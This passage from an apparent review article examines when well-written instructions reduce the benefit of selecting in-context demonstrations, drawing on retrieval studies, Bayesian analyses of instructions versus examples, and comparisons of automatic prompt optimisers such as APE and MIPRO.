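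|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 81.5 | 96.8 | 88.9 | 97.9 |
| SMCalFlow | 46.4 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 62.8 |
| Overnight | 54.7 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 70.2 |

Retrieval added 14 to 15 points without grammars and 9 to 10 points with them, so about two-thirds of the benefit of choosing examples remained. The comparison combines two experiments, and retrieval had the advantage of a pool of 128 to 1,436 labelled examples.

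Another test suggests why retrieval still helped. When the researchers gave Codex a small grammar for each query, containing only the rules needed for the correct answer, accuracy with fixed examples rose to 83.6% on SMCalFlow and 96.5% on Overnight. Such a grammar reveals much of the answer, but the size of the improvement suggests that Codex had trouble identifying which rules applied to a query. Retrieved examples help with this because similar requests tend to use similar rules.

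Codex is an old model, and newer ones may be better at using a complete grammar. The best test would be to give a current model the full list of MTOP names and compare random examples with retrieved ones.

### Changing only the format

Srivastava and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to test whether the choice of examples mattered because of the output format. In one, they changed how the labels for film reviews were written. SST-2's "positive" became "POSITIVE", while "negative" stayed in lower case. SST-5's labels included "NeUtRaL" and "VERY POSITIVE". The table shows the NICE values, where 1 means that performance was the same for every group of examples.

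| Task | No instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, usual labels | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, odd labels | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| SST-5, usual labels | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SST-5, odd labels | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Without an instruction, the odd spellings made the choice of examples matter more, even though the reviews were no harder to classify. A detailed instruction removed most of this effect. An unusual format does not by itself require well-chosen examples if a sentence can describe the format.

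The other experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose solutions use an unusual notation. One line reads "Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May", and the final answer follows four hash signs. The researchers scored the final number and the notation separately. When they replaced no instruction with a detailed one, NICE rose from 0.91 to 0.98 for the final number but only from 0.72 to 0.74 for the notation.

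Srivastava and colleagues conclude that examples mainly teach the format. This explains why a model needs examples, but every GSM8K solution uses the same notation, so it doesn't explain why the choice of examples matters. Perhaps solutions to similar problems show more clearly how often to insert a calculation. If the instruction did not describe the notation, adding a description might also have raised the lower value.

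### When correct examples do harm

Choosing examples can also matter because some correct ones make a model less accurate. Qiu, Peng and colleagues showed this on SST-2 in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (May 2026). They used 32 examples per prompt and replaced a growing share of them with altered versions that were still correct. For instance, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed its label from positive to negative.

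Every example and query came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis and output only "positive" or "negative". The researchers repeated each test with 100 random seeds. The table shows average accuracy on unaltered reviews, by the percentage of examples altered:

| Model | No examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
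| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

With only altered examples, Llama 2 7B did little better than guessing and much worse than with no examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models treat the reversed meaning as part of the task and apply it to ordinary reviews with similar wording. Irrelevant examples did less damage. Llama 2 7B still scored 85.6% when the researchers replaced all 32 inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

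This is a stress test, and random selection from a varied pool would rarely produce such an extreme prompt. Every model in the table scored at least 98% when a quarter of the examples were altered. The largest Gemma and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected even when all the examples were altered.

The effect was larger when the test reviews were altered too. With 32 ordinary examples, Qwen2.5 32B got 37.3% of these reviews right. Replacing eight of the examples with altered ones raised its accuracy to 85.2%, and replacing all 32 raised it to 99.2%. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 46.1% with ordinary examples to 93.9% with altered ones. Matching the examples to the queries made a large difference even though the prompt already named the task and both labels.

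Gemma 4 31B got 99.9% right with either kind of example, but the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models did worse with matching examples. Nobody tested whether adding a sentence about negation to the instruction would have had the same effect as altering the examples.

The researchers also altered examples without changing their answers. In a logic task with eight examples, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises. On the hardest problems, altering every example lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9%, but Qwen3.5 27B's only from 87.1% to 86.6%. In a test with complex mathematics problems, adding irrelevant numbers to all 16 examples lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 50.5% to 28.2%, but did not lower the scores of the 13B and 70B versions.

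### Translating with a grammar book

A very long description can still leave out what a query needs, as translation into a rare language shows. Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, has so little written text that language models have hardly seen it in training. It has a 500-page grammar book, which contains both explanations and translated example sentences. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested the explanations and the examples separately with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference.

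| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The translated sentences and words, as printed | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| About 1,200 translated sentences, reformatted | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Five retrieved sentences for each word of the query | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

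For translation into Kalamang, the retrieved sentences did better than the whole book with less than a hundredth of the text, and beat the complete set of reformatted sentences by 12 points. Retrieval had almost no advantage over the complete set for translation into English. The study did not test an equally small random selection, which would probably have contained few of the words each query needed.

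Aycock and colleagues then checked whether vocabulary could explain the scores. For each kind of prompt, they measured coverage, the share of the distinct words in the test sentences that also appeared in the prompt, and fitted a straight line:

score = a + b × coverage

All the results lay within the line's 95% confidence interval. Adding the explanations to the translated material raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but the extra words in the explanations could account for that. The analysis covered too few kinds of prompt to rule out a small benefit from the explanations themselves.

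The book is also a poor test of what a good description could do, because its author wrote it to describe the language for linguists, not to teach people to translate. Combining the book's examples with a structured list of grammatical features worked slightly better than the examples alone for labelling the parts of Kalamang words, but the results for translation were mixed.

The pattern was similar for Nepali, which models have seen in training. Retrieved sentences raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for translating into Nepali from 28.6 to 37.6, while a Nepali grammar lowered it to 24.3. Gemini already translated Nepali much better than Llama, and neither the sentences nor the grammar changed its score by more than a point.

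### A moderation task with explained labels

In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (March 2026) compared random and retrieved examples for detecting illegal promotions on Twitter and in search results. Their detailed instruction listed every label and explained what each one meant. One version of the task had two labels, "illicit" and "benign". The other had 13, including "drug", "fraud", "counterfeit" and "hacking".

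With 13 labels, retrieved examples beat random ones at every number of examples tested, whether the researchers found them with BM25 or sentence embeddings. With two labels, retrieval was better at almost every number, but its advantage shrank from about 32 examples onwards. This is good evidence that random examples are not always enough, even with the labels explained.

One possible reason is that random examples often don't include the right label, as on BANKING77. Wu and colleagues balanced the 13 categories, so four random examples include the correct category 27% of the time, and 32 include it 92% of the time. But retrieval kept a substantial advantage even with many examples, so missing labels cannot fully explain it.

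The explanations were also very brief. The one for "Gambling" was "Content related to gambling or betting activities", which adds little to the name. The instruction did not explain how to classify a post that fitted two categories, such as a fraudulent offer of forged certificates. Examples similar to the post could show how the dataset treats these cases, as they did with the political texts in Mishra and colleagues' study. Retrieval might have had a smaller advantage with a fuller instruction, or with a stronger model than Mistral 7B, the 2023 model used in the comparison.

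### Predicting whether selection will help

Selecting examples is most likely to help when each query needs a different small part of a large body of information, such as a language's vocabulary. A small set, such as six question types, fits in one sentence. A list of functions or database columns is between these in size and may still fit easily in the prompt, so adding the whole list is a sensible first step before building a retrieval system.

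The choice of examples tends to matter more when a task has more possible labels and when the boundaries between them are less clear. If there are only two labels and their meanings are obvious, examples add little unless the inputs contain something unusual, such as the negated reviews. Examples can clarify much more when there are dozens of overlapping categories, especially if the people who labelled the data followed unwritten conventions.

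Choosing examples also helps only when the pool contains close matches to the queries. A quick check is to give each query its nearest neighbour's answer, without using a language model. If these answers are often right, the neighbours contain useful information that an instruction may lack. This doesn't prove that the model needs the information, because a strong model might get the same queries right without it.

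Model size also matters, at least for resisting misleading examples. The evidence on structured answers and rare languages comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the advantage of selecting examples may now be smaller. The most reliable test is to write the best possible instruction, then compare random and retrieved examples on a few hundred queries using the intended model.

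## Why would a good description reduce the value of choosing examples?

A description and a set of demonstrations can both tell a model which of many possible tasks to perform. Once a description has identified the task, demonstrations add less information, so the choice of demonstrations matters less. Bayesian statistics makes this argument precise. In one simple mathematical setting, an accurate description is worth more than 100 demonstrations. The argument is weaker when the description might be wrong or leaves part of the task open, and language models follow Bayesian rules only roughly.

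### Weighing possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model performs a task from its prompt by inferring what kind of text it is continuing. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), they were the first to interpret in-context learning this way. A model that predicts biographies well has to recognize that a text is a biography, because biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was", the model uses the same ability to infer that the task is to give nationalities, and answers "Polish".

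In this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks it knows, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

If each demonstration is more probable under the right task than under a wrong one, every added demonstration reduces the wrong task's weight, until only the right task matters.

But prompts are unusual text. One demonstration might end with "German" and the next begin with "Mahatma Gandhi", which rarely happens in a real biography. Each join between two demonstrations therefore adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the model still reaches the best possible accuracy if the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the error from the joins. The inputs supply part of that evidence, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations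 with random labels often work nearly as well as those with correct labels.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five hidden "concepts". Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning did not appear when all the training text came from a single concept. It also failed on concepts missing from the training text, so the theory is better at explaining how a model recognises a familiar task than how it learns a new one.

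The theory covers only demonstrations, but an instruction fits in easily as another piece of evidence. If the instruction and the demonstrations are independent once the task is known, Bayes' rule gives

p(task | instruction, demonstrations) ∝ p(task) × p(instruction | task) × p(demonstration 1 | task) × … × p(demonstration k | task)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one works out the right-hand side for every task and divides each result by their total. With only two tasks, it is easier to use odds:

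final odds = starting odds × ratio for the instruction × ratio for each demonstration

Each ratio compares how probable that piece of the prompt is under the two tasks. If the piece is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose a model sorting TREC questions initially assigns equal probability to two versions of the task. The correct version counts teams and companies as human beings, while the other counts them as entities. If the query is about a baseball team, the model's chance of answering correctly is the probability it assigns to the correct version.

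In this example, which uses invented numbers, the prompt has room for one demonstration. "What is titanium?", labelled "description", is ambiguous because it fits both tasks equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A question about a company's logo, labelled "human being", identifies the right task because it is nine times as probable under that task as under the other. Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90.

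| Instruction | Odds from the instruction | Probability of the right task, ambiguous demonstration | Probability of the right task, identifying demonstration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Correctly explains the convention | 49 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| Gives the wrong convention | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With the correct instruction, the better demonstration raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points, because the probability was already near its maximum. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the choice of demonstration makes no difference.

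A misleading instruction makes the choice of examples important again, and a mildly misleading one can make it more important than it would be with no instruction. At odds of 1 to 3, the ambiguous demonstration gives a probability of 0.25 and the identifying one gives 0.75.

A long instruction can also leave the relevant odds unchanged. MTOP's detailed instruction did not list the permitted names, so it fits "the name is GET_ALARM" and "the name is CHECK_ALARM" equally well, and the first row of the table still applies to that decision. This may be why the choice of examples still mattered on MTOP with a detailed instruction, whereas on TREC a detailed instruction made it unimportant.

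### When demonstrations outweigh the instruction

The same multiplication works in the other direction, so enough good demonstrations make the instruction unimportant. The next table extends the example to several identifying demonstrations, each with a ratio of 9:

| Identifying demonstrations | Correct instruction | Misleading instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.100 | 0.880 |
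| 1 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

After the first two, each further demonstration cuts the difference to about a ninth. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, proved a general result of this kind for an idealised Bayesian model. If two prompts differ only in their instructions, A and B, and contain N demonstrations, then

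|p(answer | prompt with A) − p(answer | prompt with B)| ≤ 2β × e^(−αN)

where α and β are positive constants. The right-hand side shrinks exponentially as N grows. The result holds with high probability once N is large enough, but it doesn't tell a prompt writer how many demonstrations that takes.

The theorem requires that the tasks produce different inputs or outputs, so that the model can use demonstrations to tell them apart. If the demonstrations were ambiguous, the difference in the table would stay at 0.88 however many the prompt contained. If only one in four random demonstrations identified the task, the model would need about four times as many to reach the same certainty.

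The theorem covers prompts with a single instruction, right or wrong, and prompts with correct instructions worded differently for each demonstration. It does not cover prompts that pair each demonstration with a different incorrect instruction. The two-task example suggests why these are harder. If each identifying demonstration multiplies the odds by 9 and its wrong instruction divides them by 9, the odds stay the same.

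For such prompts, Tong and colleagues derived an upper limit on the instruction's influence that does not fall to zero. The influence may therefore persist, but this limit doesn't prove that it does.

They looked for both patterns in Qwen3-235B-A22B, using three-digit addition with 1 to 50 demonstrations. The operator served as the instruction, and they measured how sensitive the model's output was to small changes in it. Sensitivity stayed near zero with the correct plus sign. When they replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers, sensitivity started high and gradually fell. When they used a random mixture of wrong operators, sensitivity grew as they added demonstrations.

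They call the multiplication prompt "format 5", which they had defined as correct instructions in varying words, but it matches their format 4, which repeats the same incorrect instruction throughout. The theorem covers both formats, so the mistake does not affect the conclusion. However, the test measures sensitivity to the instruction, and a model can be insensitive to it and still give wrong answers.

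A separate experiment shows how much it can matter whether demonstrations identify the task. As Tong and colleagues point out, the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris could mean "capital" or "largest city". Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul fit only "largest city". They built sets of ambiguous and identifying demonstrations for two tasks: naming a sport associated with a country, and naming a person associated with a company. These are the accuracies with eight demonstrations:

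| Task | Model | Ambiguous | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | Qwen-30B-A3B | 0.164 | 0.559 |
| Sport | Qwen-235B-A22B | 0.202 | 0.602 |
| Person | Qwen-30B-A3B | 0.820 | 0.990 |
| Person | Qwen-235B-A22B | 0.648 | 0.845 |

On the sport task, the identifying demonstrations roughly tripled accuracy. A sentence such as "Name the country's traditional sport" might have removed much of the ambiguity, but the experiment compared only demonstrations.

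### Counting a description in demonstrations

If instructions and demonstrations are both evidence, we can ask how many demonstrations an instruction is worth. Researchers first asked a similar question about training data. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights, using either a generic classifier or a prompt that turned each input into a fill-in-the-blank question. They compared how many training examples each method needed to reach the same accuracy.

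On MNLI, the prompt was worth about 3,500 training examples. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and about 280 on RTE, a smaller dataset similar to MNLI. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompt did worse than the classifier.

Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, estimated that each extra rewording of an instruction was worth about 200 training examples for BART-base, another small model. Their estimates ranged from 58 to 460 across set-ups. Both studies counted examples used to update the model's weights, so their figures are weak evidence of how many demonstrations an instruction could replace in a prompt.

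Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, studied that question directly, first in a mathematical setting. A task is a list of d unknown numbers, w. Each demonstration gives an input x, also a list of d numbers, and the output

y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1. The aim is to predict the output for a new input. Before seeing a prompt, the predictor knows only that each number in w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V. In the main examples, d = 5 and V = 10.

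A description supplies a guess m for the numbers in w, and has two properties:

- Specificity, c, is 1 divided by the variance of w around the guess when the description is about the right task. With c = 100, each number is typically within about 0.1 of the guess.
- Reliability, p, is the probability that the description is about the right task. If it isn't, the guess has nothing to do with w.

The description's effective sample size is the number of extra demonstrations that would lower the error as much as the description does. If a description with four demonstrations does as well as 14 demonstrations alone, the description's effective sample size at four demonstrations is 10.

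For a fully reliable description and no demonstrations, the calculation is short:

1. With the description, each of the d numbers has an expected squared error of 1/c, so the total is d/c.
2. Without it, the error after t random demonstrations is d / (t − d − 1), provided that t is greater than d + 1 and the predictor knew almost nothing beforehand.
3. The two errors are equal when t − d − 1 = c, so t = c + d + 1.

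With c = 100 and d = 5, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations. The extra d + 1 = 6 are needed because random inputs reveal some combinations of the numbers better than others. If the demonstrations covered all combinations evenly, 100 would be enough.

### What if the description might be wrong?

A 10% chance that the description is irrelevant lowers its value from about 106 demonstrations to about 4.7. With no demonstrations to check it against, the best prediction multiplies the guess by p. For each number in w, the expected squared error is then

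E(w − pm)² = V − 2p × p(V − 1/c) + p²(V − 1/c) = (1 − p²)V + p²/c

The middle expression uses the variance of m, which is V − 1/c, and its covariance with w, which is p times as large. The rest of the derivation assumes that V is very large:

1. The term p²/c becomes negligible, so the total error over all d numbers is about (1 − p²)dV.
2. Without the description, t demonstrations pin down t of the d unknowns, as long as t is less than d. The remaining error is about (d − t)V.
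3. The two are equal when d − t = (1 − p²)d, so t = p²d.

With p = 0.9 and d = 5, this gives 4.05. The figure of 4.7 is for V = 10. The formula no longer includes specificity, so adding detail to an unreliable description hardly helps. Raising c from 1 to 100 increases the value of a reliable description from 5.9 to 106 demonstrations, but that of an unreliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

The size of this fall depends heavily on how errors are scored. Squared error penalises large mistakes, so with V = 10 the small chance that the description is irrelevant raises the expected error from 0.05 to about 9.5. In a task like TREC, where an answer is either right or wrong, following a description that is irrelevant one time in ten would lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

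Demonstrations can restore the value of an unreliable description by showing whether the description fits. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the description's value is only 6.7 after five demonstrations, 18.5 after eight, and 83.5 after 100. They therefore recommend including demonstrations with any instruction that may be wrong.

### From descriptions to the choice of examples

Neither of these 2026 theories shows how a description changes the value of selecting demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues drew all their demonstrations at random, and Tong and colleagues analysed the quality of demonstrations separately from the influence of instructions. Applying either theory to selection therefore requires an inference, which is easy to work through in Nguyen and colleagues' setting.

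Suppose every input has a 1 in one position and 0s elsewhere, so each demonstration is a noisy reading of one of the five numbers in w. A poor set of five demonstrations reads the same number five times, while a good set reads each number once. For a reliable description, the expected squared error is the sum, over the five numbers, of

1 / (precision before the demonstrations + number of readings)

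Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is 0.1 for a number the description leaves out and 100 for one it covers. In the last row below, the poor set gives information about a number the description already covers.

| Description | Error with the poor set | Error with the good set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 4.5 |
| Covers all five numbers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Covers three of the five numbers | 20.0 | 1.8 |

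Choosing the good set removes nearly nine-tenths of the error when there is no description, but makes almost no difference when the description is complete and reliable. No other set could do much better, because the description alone already reduces the error to 0.05.

The partial description is just as precise about the numbers it covers, but the choice of demonstrations still matters because only some of them reveal the other two numbers. Similarly, a good demonstration on MTOP supplies a name that the instruction leaves out.

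The choice of examples also matters when a complete description has a 10% chance of being irrelevant. Even a predictor that knew whether the description applied would have an average error of 4.1 with the poor set and 0.5 with the good one.

These results are for an ideal predictor on a linear problem. They support the general argument, but we can't use them to predict how many points choosing examples would add on a real task.

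### Do language models use descriptions this way?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models on a simpler problem. The prompt listed a few numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next one. The best answer is the distribution's unknown mean. The description was an added sentence saying where that mean came from, such as a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30.

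The Bayesian answer is a weighted average of the description's mean, m, and the average of the n numbers shown:

answer = (c × m + n × average) / (c + n)

c is 60² divided by the square of the description's standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 30 gives c = 4. If the prompt shows 548 and 431, their average is 489.5 and the answer is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) / 6 = 503. If the description gives a standard deviation of 10 instead, then c = 36 and the answer moves to 509, closer to the description's mean of 510.

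The researchers ran 200 such problems with one, two and four numbers. The table shows the median value of a c = 36 description, measured in demonstrations. In the last two columns, the description was irrelevant 10% of the time, and the prompt stated this risk and where the mean came from in those cases.

| Predictor | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, with reasoning | 10% irrelevant, no reasoning | 10% irrelevant, with reasoning |
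|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |

The Bayesian formula scored 34.6 with reliable descriptions and 5.0 with unreliable ones. Every model got less than a third of the available benefit from the reliable description without reasoning, but most came very close to the formula when they reasoned. Reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b less because it made arithmetic errors.

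As a check, the researchers gave models the same accurate descriptions but stated a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. The value for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14, close to the formula's 13.7. So these models used the stated precision and did not rely equally on every description.

This is limited evidence about ordinary prompts, because the prompt is a statistics problem and a reasoning model can work out the weighted average explicitly. It might not weigh a sentence about baseball teams in the same way. Real instructions also rarely include the probability that they are wrong.

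Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One version gave a 50% chance that the description was wrong and described the mean in that case only as "unknown". GPT-6 Sol then mostly gave the description the same weight regardless of the numbers, and only 10% of its answers were within 2 of the Bayesian answer. This rose to 90% when the prompt described what the mean might be if the description was wrong.

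Wording mattered for models without reasoning. When a c = 1 description came with a single number, the Bayesian answer gave each a weight of 0.5. Gemma 4 12B gave the description a weight of 0.34 with the original wording, and 1.00 when the prompt said the mean was "about" a value, "give or take" an amount.

A model that underuses its instructions can gain more from good demonstrations. This may have happened with the codebooks in Mishra and colleagues' study.

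### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that it is not. Their test relies on the fact that a Bayesian predictor cannot learn anything from its own guesses. Suppose a coin has come up heads in 15 of 50 flips. A Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely gives the next flip a (15 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 31% chance of heads. If the same person simulates 50 more flips and then predicts another, the prediction will vary from one simulation to the next, but it should still average 31%. Statisticians call this the martingale property:

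p(next outcome | data) = average of p(later outcome | data, simulated outcomes)

Falck and colleagues showed 50 coin flips to models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT, and had them continue the sequence. When the continuation was 25 flips long, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 often did not. When it was 100 flips long, more models fell outside that range. With numbers from a normal distribution, nearly every model failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task with written records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

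Some models' uncertainty also fell too slowly as they saw more data. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a little.

An accumulation of small errors may partly explain the failures on long sequences. A model that goes wrong on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. In ordinary in-context learning, the demonstrations are real and the model usually predicts only one answer, so errors have less chance to accumulate. The failures on short sequences are harder to dismiss, but the tests used small artificial datasets and models that are now old.

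The effect of example order is another problem for the Bayesian account. A predictor that treats examples as independent draws should give the same answer whatever their order, but GPT-3 often did not. Order does carry information in ordinary text, so a model that is Bayesian about documents need not ignore it in a prompt, which partly answers the objection. Xie and colleagues found that order changed accuracy by 10% to 40% in one of their own small models, even though they had designed the training text to fit their theory.

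These objections weaken exact figures, such as 106 demonstrations, more than they weaken the general argument about selection. That argument depends only on a good description making the model much more likely to perform the right task, and on there being less room for improvement once it does. Both could be true of a model that doesn't follow Bayes' rule closely.

A more important limitation is that demonstrations do more than identify the task. Some of Liu and colleagues' nearest neighbours contained the answer itself, so there would be a reason to choose them even with a perfect description of the task.

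## Is effort better spent on the instruction or on the examples?

The answer depends on the task and on the method used to improve each part of the prompt. In 2024, two large comparisons found that searching for good examples usually raised scores more than searching for a good instruction, and that doing both was generally best. In 2025, a method that rewrites only the instruction did better than a leading method that optimises both. Examples have helped most when a model can copy a worked solution or needs particular facts, and instructions when the task follows rules that can be put into words.

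### How a program searches for a prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation makes the comparison easier, because a program can spend similar amounts of computation on instructions and on demonstrations. It proposes candidate prompts, scores each one on labelled queries and keeps the best. For an instruction I and a set of demonstrations E, the score is usually

score(I, E) = queries answered correctly with I and E / queries tried

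An instruction optimiser varies I, a demonstration optimiser varies E, and a joint optimiser varies both.

Researchers then measure the winning prompt on separate test data, because the best score among many candidates is probably due in part to luck. Suppose 32 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a program tries each on 50 queries. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 83%, an apparent gain of 13 points due entirely to chance.

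APE, short for Automatic Prompt Engineer, is an early instruction optimiser. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, describe these steps:

1. Show a language model a few inputs with their outputs, and ask what instruction could have produced them. Sample many answers.
2. Use each proposed instruction as a prompt, without demonstrations, and score it on a small random part of the training data.
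3. Discard the low scorers and test the rest on more data, until only a few remain.
4. Score those on all the training data and return the best.

The program can also ask the model to paraphrase the best instructions and test the new versions, but this added little.

For TREC, APE might propose "Name the topic of the question" and "Say what type of answer the question asks for", and the second would score higher. It could also propose that teams and companies count as human beings, but probably only if one of the pairs in step 1 showed this. An instruction optimiser therefore needs labelled examples too, but it uses them to write the instruction instead of putting them in the prompt.

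Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT to test APE on 24 simple tasks, such as finding rhymes, with five pairs per task. APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24. The interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of results, was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human-written ones. Adding demonstrations to APE's instructions made results worse on three tasks, perhaps because APE had chosen the instructions for how well they worked without demonstrations.

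MIPRO is a joint optimiser for programs that call a language model several times. One such program might write a search query, read the results and then answer a question, with a separate prompt for each stage. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, built MIPRO to work in three steps:

1. Run the program on training inputs and keep the runs that score well. Each stage's input and output in a successful run becomes a possible demonstration for that stage.
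2. Ask a language model to write several instructions for each stage, after showing it a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the successful runs.
3. Search for the best combination of instructions and demonstration sets, testing each on a small batch of training data.

Step 3 needs an efficient search because there can be too many combinations to test them all. With ten instructions and ten demonstration sets for each of two prompts, there are 100 options per prompt and 10,000 overall. MIPRO fits a statistical model to the scores so far to estimate which choices tend to do well, then tries more combinations that contain them. It periodically scores the most promising combinations on the full training data.

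### Evidence that demonstrations matter more

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison. It covers more than 20 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that includes logic puzzles, tracking objects as people swap them and detecting sarcasm. It also covers MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

The starting instruction was "Let's think step by step" plus a sentence on how to format the answer. Each optimiser could test 32 prompts on the validation data. The best instruction optimiser overall was ProTeGi, which asks a model to criticise the prompt's mistakes and rewrite the instruction. For demonstrations, Wan and colleagues collected questions the model had already answered correctly, along with its reasoning, and put three in each prompt. They either chose the three at random or tried 32 random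 sets and kept the best.

| Model and tasks | Instruction | No demonstrations | Random demonstrations | Best of 32 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | Starting | 60.3 | 66.9 | 71.2 |
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | Optimised | 68.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | Starting | 63.1 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | Optimised | 65.9 | 72.7 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | Starting | 75.1 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
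| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | Optimised | 80.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | Starting | 65.8 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | Optimised | 69.7 | 70.8 | 72.3 |

In every pair of rows, the starting instruction with the best set of demonstrations beat the optimised instruction with random ones. Optimising both gave the highest score on BIG-Bench Hard with all three models.

The table also shows whether choosing demonstrations helps less when the instruction is better. On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the best set added 4.3 points for PaLM 2 with the starting instruction and 5.1 with the optimised one. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the gains were 4.7 and 5.6. Better instructions did not make the choice less valuable for these two models. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash, the strongest of the three, shows the expected pattern: its gain fell from 3.2 points to 2.1. On MMLU, the choice added only 0.7 points with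 the starting instruction and 1.5 with the optimised one, so random demonstrations did almost as well as chosen ones with either instruction.

This is probably the best evidence against a general rule that good instructions make selecting examples unnecessary. But the gains came from testing sets of examples on validation data, not from choosing examples similar to the query. With the starting instruction, PaLM 2 scored 66.1 when given each query's nearest neighbours, slightly below its score with random examples. NICE can miss gains that come from testing sets on validation data.

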